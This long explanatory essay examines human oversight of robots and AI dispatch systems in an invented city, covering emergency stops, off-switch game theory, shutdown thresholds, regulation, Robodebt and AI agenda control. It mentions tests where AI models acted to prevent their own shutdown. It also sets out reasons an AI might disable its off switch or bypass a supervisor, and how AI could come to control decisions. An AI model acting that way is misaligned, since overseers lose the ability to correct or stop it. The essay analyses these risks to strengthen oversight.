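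Drills take little staff time considering the harm they might prevent. Keeping 40 people on duty around the clock takes about 168 full-time staff. If each spent four hours a month in a simulator, drills would take up about 2% of their working time. The company could also add fake requests with a known fault to the queue, as airports show baggage screeners images of weapons that aren't there. If one request in 50 were a test, each supervisor would see a bad proposal about every five hours instead of every 12 shifts, and the regulator could measure how many they caught.

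Bainbridge recommended simulators and short spells of manual work, but she pointed out that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Training can teach general strategies for unforeseen faults, and it is a mistake to train operators only to follow instructions if their job is to handle situations the instructions don't cover. An exercise also achieves little unless someone acts on the results. San Francisco had something like a rehearsal on 8 June 2025, during another emergency. SFMTA reports that dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Then, too, the company acted only after the mayor sent a text. Six months later the hotline failed in the same way. The agency now wants companies to test their emergency plans with the city, on paper and, if the city asks, on the road, and to update the plans as fleets grow.

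Some evidence supports the reply that questions will become rarer. Waymo told Markey that software improvements had materially reduced requests per mile, although California's figures showed no improvement between the second and third quarters of 2026. Suppose the city's software learns to answer nine out of ten questions by itself. The 40 requests an hour that still reach supervisors are the hard ones, and each takes 15 minutes. The work falls from 20 staff hours per hour to 10, so the council can cut the supervisors from 40 to 20 and still keep the same share of their time free.

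On an ordinary day this is an improvement, because people have time to think and the questions are worth thinking about. But 20 supervisors can now answer only 80 requests an hour. If a fault leads just one car in 20 to ask a hard question each hour, demand rises to about 232, nearly three times what they can answer. Each supervisor also ordinarily handles two requests an hour instead of ten, and no longer sees the easy cases that show what normal looks like. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to step in.

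The council could keep all 40 supervisors and use the quiet hours for drills and manual care work. But each year it would pay for 20 more people than the ordinary workload requires, and it has already decided that carers it didn't need for the ordinary workload were too expensive to keep.

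## Stopping the robots

A supervisor who has fallen behind, or who no longer trusts a robot's proposals, may still be able to stop it. This takes less judgment than correcting the robot, because nobody has to work out what it should have done instead. But stopping gets harder with scale. Anyone in the room can stop a care robot by pressing a button, but a company operating 4,000 cars has to reach each one by radio to halt them all. If the council halts the dispatch system, the city loses everything the system now provides.

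### One machine

An emergency stop in an ordinary factory works in three steps, which *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls detection, evaluation and reaction. Someone presses the button or walks through a light curtain, a row of light beams across an opening. A safety controller, separate from the machine's normal software, checks the signal. It then opens two heavy switches that cut power to the motors. Either switch is enough, so the stop still works if one jams. In the paper's reference design, from Siemens, detection and evaluation together should fail dangerously only about six times in a billion hours.

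Engineers call an immediate power cut a Stop Category 0. It suits a robot arm bolted to the floor, because brakes lock the joints when the power goes and the arm needs no software to stay still. But a humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If someone cuts the power while it is walking, it falls and may land on them.

For a humanoid, the safe state is therefore to stand still with the power on, which depends on the robot's own balancing software. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap. They built a small work cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid picks up one-inch cubes behind a light curtain. When someone breaks the beam or presses the stop button, the safety controller sends the robot a radio message to stand still. The robot should also stand still if it loses contact, and it may not move again until a person resets the system. The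 team could use established methods to assess everything up to the outgoing message, but not the robot's response, because it runs on a computer that nobody has rated for safety. An emergency stop, strictly defined, is independent of the normal software, so the humanoid doesn't have one.

Makers have proposed several ways around this. Agility Robotics wants its warehouse humanoid to have time to put down its load and perhaps get onto its hands and knees before switching off, according to t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen*. In a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint, the founder of Neura Robotics described a 176-pound model that first tries to regain its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. Other makers avoid the problem by putting the robot on a wheeled base with the heavy battery at the bottom. This design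 would suit many care tasks, but it wouldn't help a resident the robot was lifting when its arms went limp.

A robot can also estimate whether it is able to stop upright. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a stopping program for the G1 and two estimators that use the robot's current posture and movement to predict whether a stop would succeed. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimators have given favourable readings several times in a row. Otherwise it switches its joints to damping, which resists movement, and falls.

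In 179,650 simulated trials that began from recorded human movements, the stopping program succeeded 96.4% of the time. Success stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres a second and dropped at higher speeds. Of the stops that the estimators approved, 99.78% worked. The estimators approved 3.89% of the stops that were bound to fail. If both figures come from the same trials, they also rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked. This caution makes sense if a failed stop is worse than a controlled fall, but it also causes more falls, which is a bad trade-off in a small flat.

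*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) suggests always keeping the robot in states from which it can stop safely. This could mean walking slowly near people. Ding and colleagues note that this kind of learned monitor gives a probability rather than the guarantee that certification requires.

### Standards and the robot in Beijing

There is no certified way yet to stop a balancing humanoid. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, that is supposed to set the safety requirements. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review. Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 said the project began in May 2025 and should lead to publication around May 2028, ZDNet Korea reported. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. Franklin noted that standards are voluntary until customers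 or regulators demand certification. The head of the working group, Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, wants the standard to set the goal and leave the method to designers, according to t3n.

The draft covers only industrial sites that exclude the public or restrict its access. It would apply to some of the invented city's warehouse machines if they need active balancing, but not to its 8,000 home-care robots. For those, ISO refers readers to other standards, such as ISO 13482 on service robots. China may set its own rules. Its industry ministry has proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, some on safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

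An incident at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 has become a popular example of a robot that people couldn't switch off. A video shows a humanoid thrashing on its back while staff try to restrain it. Its remote-control link had reportedly failed, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* and Adnkronos' *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti*. NDTV adds that the engineers appeared to struggle to power it down. A column in Mint goes further, claiming that staff had to pin the robot down to switch it off.

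The footage supports the accounts of the thrashing and the struggle. The rest is less certain, because the reports seem to draw on the same viral video, and none of them names the maker or quotes anyone who was operating the robot. *Sự cố robot hình người mất kiểm soát quẫy đạp liên tục*, in the regional newspaper Báo Lâm Đồng, reports that staff used force instead of an emergency stop, but gives no source. It is therefore unknown whether the robot had such a stop, whether anyone tried it, or whether it failed. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* attributes the thrashing to a technical malfunction, and nothing suggests that the robot was resisting people.

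The fail-passive gap cannot explain why the robot in Beijing kept moving, because the robot was already on the floor and cutting its power could not have made it fall. The Mint column calls for a hardware switch that stops a home robot's movement without Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot's cooperation. Such a switch would have been the right way to stop the Beijing robot once it was on the floor, but using it a few seconds earlier, while the robot was still standing, would have been dangerous.

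### A fleet

An operator can't go to every robot in a fleet and press its stop button, so the fleet needs remote disabling, a single command for many robots to stop or refuse new work. This works only if the network is up, each robot can confirm that the command is genuine, and the robot's software carries it out. If 2% of the city's 20,000 robots are in lifts, basements and other places without a signal, 400 of them will keep working.

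Engineers can reverse the arrangement, so that a robot needs a regular signal to continue and stops when the signal fails, as in Ding and colleagues' cell. Robots in basements would then stop without receiving an order, but a network failure would stop the whole fleet even when nothing was wrong with the robots. A compromise is to give each robot permission to work for, say, ten minutes at a time. It can then keep working through a short network failure, but also for up to ten minutes after the council has ordered it to stop. That delay may be acceptable for a parcel robot but far too long for a robot that is hurting someone.

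A fleet that has stopped can still do harm. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the roads of Wuhan because of a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that the suspected failure triggered the cars' safety stops. Some passengers were stuck on an expressway, and there were minor collisions. AP describes a passenger whose screen said staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed an SOS button, was told help was on its way, and then opened the door and got out alone. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that others waited for hours. The police knew of no injuries.

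Caixin puts Apollo Go's fleet in Wuhan at over 1,000 cars, so most of them may have kept running. The police did not explain the failure, and nobody had ordered a shutdown. The outage is therefore weak evidence about how well remote disabling works, but good evidence about where an order to halt immediately would leave cars, since they would also stop wherever they happened to be. Even one stopped car can matter, as when a Waymo delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco blackout.

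Suppose 2,000 of the invented city's cars are moving when the council orders them to halt. If 40 crews each need half an hour to remove a car, clearing the streets takes 25 hours. If the council instead orders the cars to park at the nearest safe kerb, and 95% manage it, the crews have 100 cars to remove and finish in an hour and a quarter. But parking requires the driving software to work, and the council may have ordered the stop because it no longer trusted that software. The humanoid that has to balance in order to stop poses the same problem.

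A single switch for the whole fleet is also a risk, because an intruder or a careless employee could use it. The operator can require two people to confirm the order, but that slightly delays the stop in every real emergency.

### When an AI system has a reason to accept a stop

The dispatch system is software, so it has no motors to disconnect. The council could cut the power to the system's computers if it knew where all the copies were running. It could also order the system to stop, but AI models have acted to prevent their own shutdown in some tests, so the council can't assume the system would comply.

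*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when a robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone. A robot that pursues a fixed goal usually can't achieve it once it is off, so it has a reason to disable the switch, even if it has no instinct for survival. The robot in the paper instead tries to maximise U, the value of its action to a person, but isn't sure what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. Being off is worth 0.

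On its own, the robot can do no better than max(E[U], 0), where E means the average over everything it considers possible. It acts if the average is positive and switches itself off if not. If it waits, and the person presses the switch exactly when the action would be bad for her, the average result is E[max(U, 0)]. This is never worse:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

This is because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average is never less than E[U] or 0. The person's decision gives the robot new information, so the robot gains by deferring whenever it is unsure whether the action would turn out good or bad.

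Suppose the dispatch system is considering a new timetable for care visits. The timetable is worth 10 if it suits the residents and −30 if it doesn't. The table compares acting at once with deferring to a person who always judges correctly. The last column shows how often she could be wrong, both by approving a bad timetable and by rejecting a good one, before deferring became the worse choice.

| Chance that the timetable is good, in the system's estimate | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Gain from deferring | Error rate at which the gain is gone |
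|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 6 | 43% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 | 3% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The gain shrinks as the system becomes more certain and disappears at 100%, because the person can't tell the system anything new. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the gain can become a loss. A supervisor who is wrong 5% of the time is well worth asking in the first row, but in the second row the system would do better by ignoring her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

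They also derived a general formula for cases in which the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here Δ is the gain from deferring, π(U) is the chance that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′(U) is how fast that chance rises as the action gets better for her. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is unsure and the person's choices depend closely on what is good for her. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she pressed the switch at random.

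Robots should not be made as unsure as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful. They also found that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from, so it could be large for a dispatch system that directs 20,000 robots.

The result also depends on the person being the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a third condition for deference, alongside the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that if each side knows things the other doesn't, the robot can have a reason to disable the switch even when the person reasons perfectly. Suppose the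 care system detects through a sensor that a resident has collapsed behind a locked door, while the supervisor sees only a robot about to break in. She sensibly stops it, because most such break-ins would be mistakes. A system whose only goal was the resident's welfare would do better to bypass her. According to the paper, simple attempts to restore the incentive to defer can backfire.

The game models one decision by an ideal reasoner, so it can't predict how a particular robot will behave, but it suggests that deference is a weak foundation for an emergency stop. People need the stop most when the system is confidently wrong, which is also when it has the least reason to defer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead treats a shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. A system built this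 way wouldn't weigh the command against the benefits of a better timetable. Designers would still have to build this into a real system, and the council would still want a way to cut the power.

### Why people may not use a switch that works

Even a perfect switch is useless if nobody dares to press it. Suppose officials suspect that the dispatch system is doing serious harm. Let p be the probability that they are right, H the harm that stopping the system would avoid if they are, and C the cost of stopping it, which the city pays either way. Stopping avoids pH of harm on average, so it pays when pH is greater than C:

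p > C/H

Suppose H is 1,000. In year 1 the city still has 2,000 carers who can take over the visits, so the loss from stopping is small, say 10. The council should then stop the system if it thinks serious harm is more than 1% likely. By year 8 most of the carers have gone and the hospital relies on the robots, so suppose the loss has risen to 400. The council should now stop the system only if the probability is above 40%. If an engineer persuades it that the probability is 15%, it should stop the system in year 1 but leave it running in year 8, even though the switch, the law and the danger are the same in both years.

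The difference in evidence is larger than it appears from the two percentages. An official who starts out believing there is a 1% chance that the system is harmful is already at the threshold in year 1, so the slightest further sign of trouble is enough to justify stopping it. To get from 1% to 40%, she needs evidence that is 66 times as likely if the system is harmful as if it isn't, and she may have to get that evidence from the operating company. If the cost of stopping ever exceeded 1,000, even certainty that the system is harmful would not justify pressing the switch.

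The model treats H and C as known amounts in the same unit, although H may be a risk of deaths next month and C thousands of missed visits tomorrow. It also leaves out who bears them. The frail residents whom a stop would harm may not be the people the system is harming, and a council can reasonably refuse to add the harms to the two groups together. C is also hard to estimate. Under the rule in Ding and colleagues' cell, a person has to clear each robot before it moves again. If this took one minute per robot, the city's 40 supervisors would need more than eight hours to clear them all after a false alarm, before anyone had begun to restore the disrupted services.

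The formula also assumes that the stop works fully and that officials decide only once. If a stop that costs 400 has only an 80% chance of preventing a harm of 1,000, the threshold rises from 40% to 50%. If the stop works fully but officials wait for better evidence while half the harm happens, only 500 is left to avoid, and the threshold rises to 80%. A council can therefore become more convinced that it should have stopped the system earlier while its reason to stop it now gets weaker. Waiting makes more sense if the evidence will arrive quickly or the harm is easy to undo. If the harm might be permanent, many people would want to stop the system earlier than the formula recommends, because it treats a small chance of disaster as no worse than a certain loss of the same average size.

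The numbers are invented, and a real city might not behave this way. Frightened officials may shut a system down long before the evidence reaches any threshold, or never consider a threshold. But whatever the exact figures, if dependence makes stopping a system more harmful and nothing else changes, people need more evidence before stopping is worthwhile.

### Stopping part of the system

The council can usually restrict part of a system without stopping all of it. Suppose it suspects that the dispatch system is unlocking homes it shouldn't. It could withdraw the system's permission to open front doors at night and leave everything else running. If this causes a loss of 20 and prevents 500 of the 1,000, it is worthwhile at any probability above 4%. At 15%, the council should take this step, though a full stop would still be a mistake.

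After the partial stop, a full stop is harder to justify. It would add another 380 in losses and avoid another 500, so it would need a probability above 76%. Going no further than the partial stop is reasonable if officials have correctly identified the dangerous part. If they have stopped the wrong part, they have lost 20, the harm continues, and they may be falsely reassured. They should keep checking whether the harm has fallen, and they need to be able to cut one permission without disturbing the rest, which an engineer has to make possible beforehand.

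The council can also ask for a safe degraded mode, in which machines do less but don't simply freeze. What counts as safe differs from one kind of machine to another:

| Machines | Danger if they halt at once | Safer degraded mode | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | Blocked roads and stranded riders | Drive slowly to a kerb and park | Sensors and driving software |
| Home-care robots | A resident left half lifted | Lower the person, then stand still and call a carer | Balance and grip |
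| Delivery machines | Blocked doorways and undelivered medicine | Finish urgent deliveries only | Navigation and a reliable list of urgent orders |
| Pumps and valves | Loss of water | Hold a safe setting until staff take over | Local controls and people who know how to use them |

The last column shows the weak point of every degraded mode. If the robots' normal software contains the fault, a fallback that uses the same software may fail too. A small separate controller is better where it can do the job, such as holding a valve in position, but it can't yet walk a humanoid safely out of someone's bedroom. For such machines, the safest measure may be to limit in advance what they do, for instance by forbidding a care robot to lift anyone unless a person nearby could finish the lift.

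The council could also measure how disruptive a stop is by trying one. It might switch the care robots in a single district to their degraded mode for an hour, after warning residents and placing human carers nearby. If 500 residents live there and 20 have a visit due in that hour, three or four carers could probably cover it. The trial would give the council a figure for C that didn't come from the operating company. The council couldn't simply multiply that figure by the number of districts, because in a full stop the carers who helped in one district would be needed in all the others too.

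## Laws, regulators and elections

If residents elect a council to bring back human visits, the council needs the power to change the dispatch system's goals, because stopping all or part of the system would not give it new ones. Existing law gives people many ways to reject a machine's action or take an unsafe product off the market, but much less power over the machine's goals.

### What current rules let people order

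| Rule | Who can order what | How fast | On whose information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An overseer can reject an output or stop the system. A national authority can demand a correction, withdrawal or recall. | Seconds for the overseer. The company has at most 15 working days once the authority has found a breach. | The maker's documents, the system's logs and the authority's own tests |
| EU Machinery Regulation | A remote supervisor can stop or restart a mobile machine or send it to a safe position. A national authority can restrict or recall the product. | Seconds for the supervisor, often months for the authority | Data from the machine and the maker's technical file |
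| US vehicle recalls | The manufacturer can start a recall, or the federal regulator NHTSA can order one. | Five working days for the manufacturer to report a defect it has identified. A forced recall can take years. | Mainly the manufacturer's reports, plus complaints and NHTSA's investigations |
| China's planned ethics standard | A user could end a humanoid's emotional mode. | One touch, once the standard exists | The user's own experience |

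Article 14 of the AI Act contains the broadest duty of human oversight. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that keeps road traffic or a water supply safe. The maker must design the system so that its overseer can understand its limits, notice odd behaviour, reject its output and stop it in a safe state. The overseer should also be aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary training and authority.

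Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in products with their own safety laws from August 2027. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

If the invented city were in the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act could let a supervisor stop dispatch from closing a water main, but not change dispatch's goal. The council could ask the operating company for a new goal. If the council substantially modified a high-risk system itself, the Act would treat the council as the maker and give it all the maker's duties.

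A national authority could force the company to correct a system that breaks the Act, but this takes time. Suppose the Act covers the care service and a fault causes a death. The company has up to ten days to report the death. If the authority then investigates for two months and gives the company the full 15 working days to correct the system, the robots will make about 1.5 million more visits before that deadline. The authority can act sooner against a serious risk, but it needs evidence, most of which the company holds.

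Under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, an autonomous mobile machine, such as a delivery robot, must where relevant send information to a remote supervisor who can stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not operate when this function is inactive. The Regulation also requires emergency stops, except where one would not lessen the risk. The maker of a humanoid that would fall on someone if it lost power might try to use this exception. Driverless cars mostly come under separate vehicle laws.

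A single recall decision can affect a whole fleet. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reported that Waymo's June 2026 recall followed several incidents in which its cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update, so the cars need not visit a garage. The company can install the update long before the formal recall. When Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in May 2025 because they could hit gates and chains, it told NHTSA that it had finished updating them the previous December.

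NHTSA can order a recall if a manufacturer refuses to start one, but first it has to investigate and hear the manufacturer's side. It also depends heavily on what the company reports, and Cruise left the dragging out of its account. A recall deals only with defects and breaches of safety standards, so NHTSA could not use one to make Waymo drive fewer empty miles or serve a poorer district.

The button in China's planned standard for humanoid robots would end only the robot's emotional mode, in which it acts as a companion, though some headlines could give the impression that every humanoid will get an off switch. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) adds that users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact beforehand, and that each robot would need a tamper-proof identifier. If a resident of the invented city pressed the button while a robot was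 lifting her, the robot might stop comforting her, but it would go on lifting. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that other standards in the same package of nine cover electrical and mechanical safety.

The standard is also at an earlier stage than "draft" suggests. N1's *Kina uvodi etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) explains that officials asked whether to begin the work, not about a final text, although Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) describes draft standards open for comment from 2 to 9 December. Each project then has 18 months for drafting, so a text might not exist before mid-2028. The drafters include the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot, which know what the machines can do but also have a commercial interest in how strict the rules are.

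Even so, the Chinese plan comes closer to regulating a robot's goals than a recall does. It would bar makers from designing robots that encourage users' emotional dependence, even if the robots never injure anyone. The AI Act already bans some harmful manipulation on similar grounds. Such rules forbid certain goals but let the company or its customer choose among the rest.

### Oversight on paper

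Requiring human oversight can also make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that they all assume people can reliably judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, which the evidence suggests they mostly can't.

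If he is right, the policy fails to prevent the harm and also makes the system easier to defend. An agency or vendor criticized for a faulty algorithm can answer that a person makes the final decision, so neither has to show that the algorithm is good enough to use. If the city's supervisors rushed through the requests in the bad hour, a court or council that saw only the approvals might let robots do things it would never have allowed without human supervision.

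In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person near an automated system, such as its overseer, can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In one of her cases, the crash of Air France Flight 447, attention focused on the pilots' errors rather than on how automation had shaped their work.

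The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits her description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault because she had been looking at her phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's poor safety management and its failure to guard against drivers becoming complacent. Uber had given her the kind of monitoring task that Bainbridge had warned about decades earlier.

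A city still needs responsible people, who can explain decisions, refuse illegal orders and lose their jobs. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* warns that, without legal safeguards, AI makes power "illegible to the public". *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) compares AI agents with a US president. Voters can remove a president who takes more risks than they like, and other elected bodies can check him. AI agents may face little democratic oversight, and people may not find out what the agents did or why. If no official answers for a care robot's choices, a resident who objects has nobody to persuade or vote against.

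Elish's argument counts against holding the nearest person responsible. It applies much less to someone with real power over the system, which in the city would be whoever can hire more supervisors, delay an update or suspend the service. A supervisor with three minutes per request can do none of these things. She should be held responsible for ignoring an obvious danger, but not for a workload that someone else chose.

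Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before approving the system. For example, the city could publish how well its supervisors handled fake requests before it let robots open front doors. This is better than requiring a signature on every request. It would delay some useful systems, though, and a council could still accept bad evidence if the agency that wants the system also designs the test.

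### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long an automated system can continue after people with legal knowledge have objected to it. The government began the scheme in 2015 to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received, and automated it in 2016. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, called it "neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 *Report*.

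The scheme's simple error was to treat a person's annual income as if it had been earned evenly through the year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme could then make it look as if she had hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. She had to find old payslips to prove otherwise, or the department could claim a debt.

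Government lawyers warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averages would probably need a change in the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an average alone could not establish a debt, and he made similar rulings later that year. But each decision settled only one person's case, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. An appeal might have led to a published ruling that affected the whole scheme, but the government did not appeal, and the scheme continued for another 32 months.

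Going to court did not guarantee a general ruling either. After Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left little for the court to decide. Deanna Amato's later case forced the government to address whether the method was lawful. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, concluded that it was not. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone. Eight days later the Federal Court declared, with the government's consent, that Amato's debt had no legal basis.

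When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class-action settlement in June 2021, he said the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people without a legal basis, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had promised refunds in May 2020, and the settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

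Australians had also voted in a federal election in May 2019. The government won, and the scheme ran for six more months. The result does not show that voters approved of Robodebt, since an election covers hundreds of issues and the public had not seen the 2014 advice. Replacing the government might have ended the scheme earlier, but voters could not vote on the averaging rule separately.

Robodebt used data matching and arithmetic, with no AI, and officials could have switched it off at any time. It is therefore strong evidence about institutions that defend an automated system, but little evidence about systems that resist people. In the invented city, as with Robodebt, a decision in one case might not change the rule behind it. If a tribunal ordered dispatch to restore one resident's morning visit, the company could comply that day and leave everyone else's schedule as it was. To change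 the service for everyone, someone would need a ruling on how dispatch ranks residents and the power to check that the company had applied it to all 16,000.

### Counting who can decide

Tribunals and elections give people formal power. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, proposes a way to measure how much of that power people still have as AI systems take part in more decisions. It starts from decisive coalitions, which are groups whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive.

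The researchers track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. These can change in different ways. Automation can remove people from decisions, which the researchers call human disenfranchisement. AI systems can also join the coalitions (AI enfranchisement) or gain agenda control, the power to shape which options reach the people who decide.

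Suppose the city's council has five seats and decides by majority. Any three members can pass a measure, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems hold k of the seats, the number of minimal coalitions made up only of humans is the number of ways to choose three people from the remaining 5 − k:

| Seats held by AI systems | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
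| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With AI systems in two of the five seats, humans still have a majority, but only one of the ten possible three-member majorities is all-human. The three people can pass anything they all agree on. If they split two to one and the AI systems vote together, the AI systems decide. If each person were equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, the people would split in three votes out of four. Real councillors often vote as a party, so they might agree much more often. Copies of the same AI system might vote together almost every time.

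The minimal coalitions have three members in every row, so their size alone would not reveal the change. It would reveal a cut in the council from five human members to three, because two people could then pass a measure instead of three. For high-stakes fields, Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. If the city required at least two people in each of them, it could give AI systems at most one of the five seats.

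Few governments are likely to give AI systems real votes soon. Albania's prime minister named an AI system as minister for public procurement in 2025, but it acted under his authority. An AI system could still in effect control two votes on a council of five people if two members always voted as it advised. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, therefore recommends tracking how often people override AI advice, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI handles. A low override rate could mean that councillors defer to the AI or that its advice is excellent. Recording each councillor's own judgment before she sees the recommendation, at least for a sample of votes, would help distinguish the two.

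Moon and Boudreaux call the model's end point the terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Taken literally, this also describes a human dictator, or a council that can act only by unanimous vote, so it matters who is in the last coalition as well as how many coalitions remain. If AI systems controlled it, people would need the AI systems' agreement to regain power. Boudreaux adds that people might by then lack the skills to govern, and that removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. The researchers therefore also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. The mathematics shows that the terminal state is possible within the model, but not whether any society is moving towards it or how fast.

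A vote is also only part of getting something done. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a paper about systems of AI agents, uses minimal coalitions too, but to examine who can bring about an outcome. In one example, the outcome is compensation reaching a client's account. Requesting and approving the payment both contribute, but neither is enough if the money never arrives.

By this standard, the city's council is weaker than its seats suggest. Three councillors can vote for morning visits, but residents get them only if dispatch changes the schedule. Dispatch is therefore a necessary fourth member of all ten coalitions that could secure morning visits, so none is all-human, even though no AI system has a seat. Dispatch alone is sufficient to keep visits in the afternoon, because it only has to leave the schedule unchanged. In year 1 the council could have turned to its carers instead, but by year 8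 it has too few of them.

### Who writes the options

An AI that controls the agenda can make a vote almost meaningless, even if humans hold every seat and dispatch carries out every order. List's *Social Choice Theory* describes one of the field's central questions as how a group can choose a winner "from a given set of options". In the city, the council might get its options from dispatch, because only dispatch has the data to work out which timetables are feasible.

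Suppose there are ten possible care plans, and a majority of the council would rank them consistently from best to worst. Dispatch selects two for the vote. It can get any plan adopted except the worst by pairing it with one the majority ranks lower. To get the ninth-best plan adopted, it presents the ninth and the tenth. The council holds a fair vote, all ten minimal coalitions are human, and the ninth-best plan wins. Even if dispatch chose the two plans at random, the best one would reach the council only one time in five.

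Showing every option does not always solve this. Suppose the council considers three plans, R for robots, C for carers and M for a mixture. Two councillors rank them R, C, M. Two others rank them C, M, R, and the fifth ranks them M, R, C. By majority vote, R beats C, C beats M, and M beats R. There is no overall favourite, so the order of voting determines the result if everyone votes sincerely:

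| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C against M | C | C against R | R |
| R against C | R | R against M | M |
| R against M | M | M against C | C |

Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the plan, even though the minutes will record two proper votes. Councillors who noticed this could vote tactically, but they would have to know one another's preferences.

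Human officials have always had some of this power, and a skilled clerk can use it on an inattentive council. But councillors can question a clerk about the plans she left out, and another official may know about them. Boudreaux worries that people would not know about the options an AI system excluded. Dispatch could exclude an option without having a hidden motive. If the company has told it to list only plans that fit the current budget and the hospital's discharge hours, it may never list restoring human visits, which breaks both limits. The list would be accurate by those criteria, but a council with a mandate to bring back carers would never get to vote on doing so.

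An election can have the same weakness. If both candidates for mayor use dispatch's figures to work out what the city can afford, they may both offer residents robot visits and differ only on the timetable. A candidate could still promise human visits, but her opponent would point out that the city's own system had found no feasible way to provide them.

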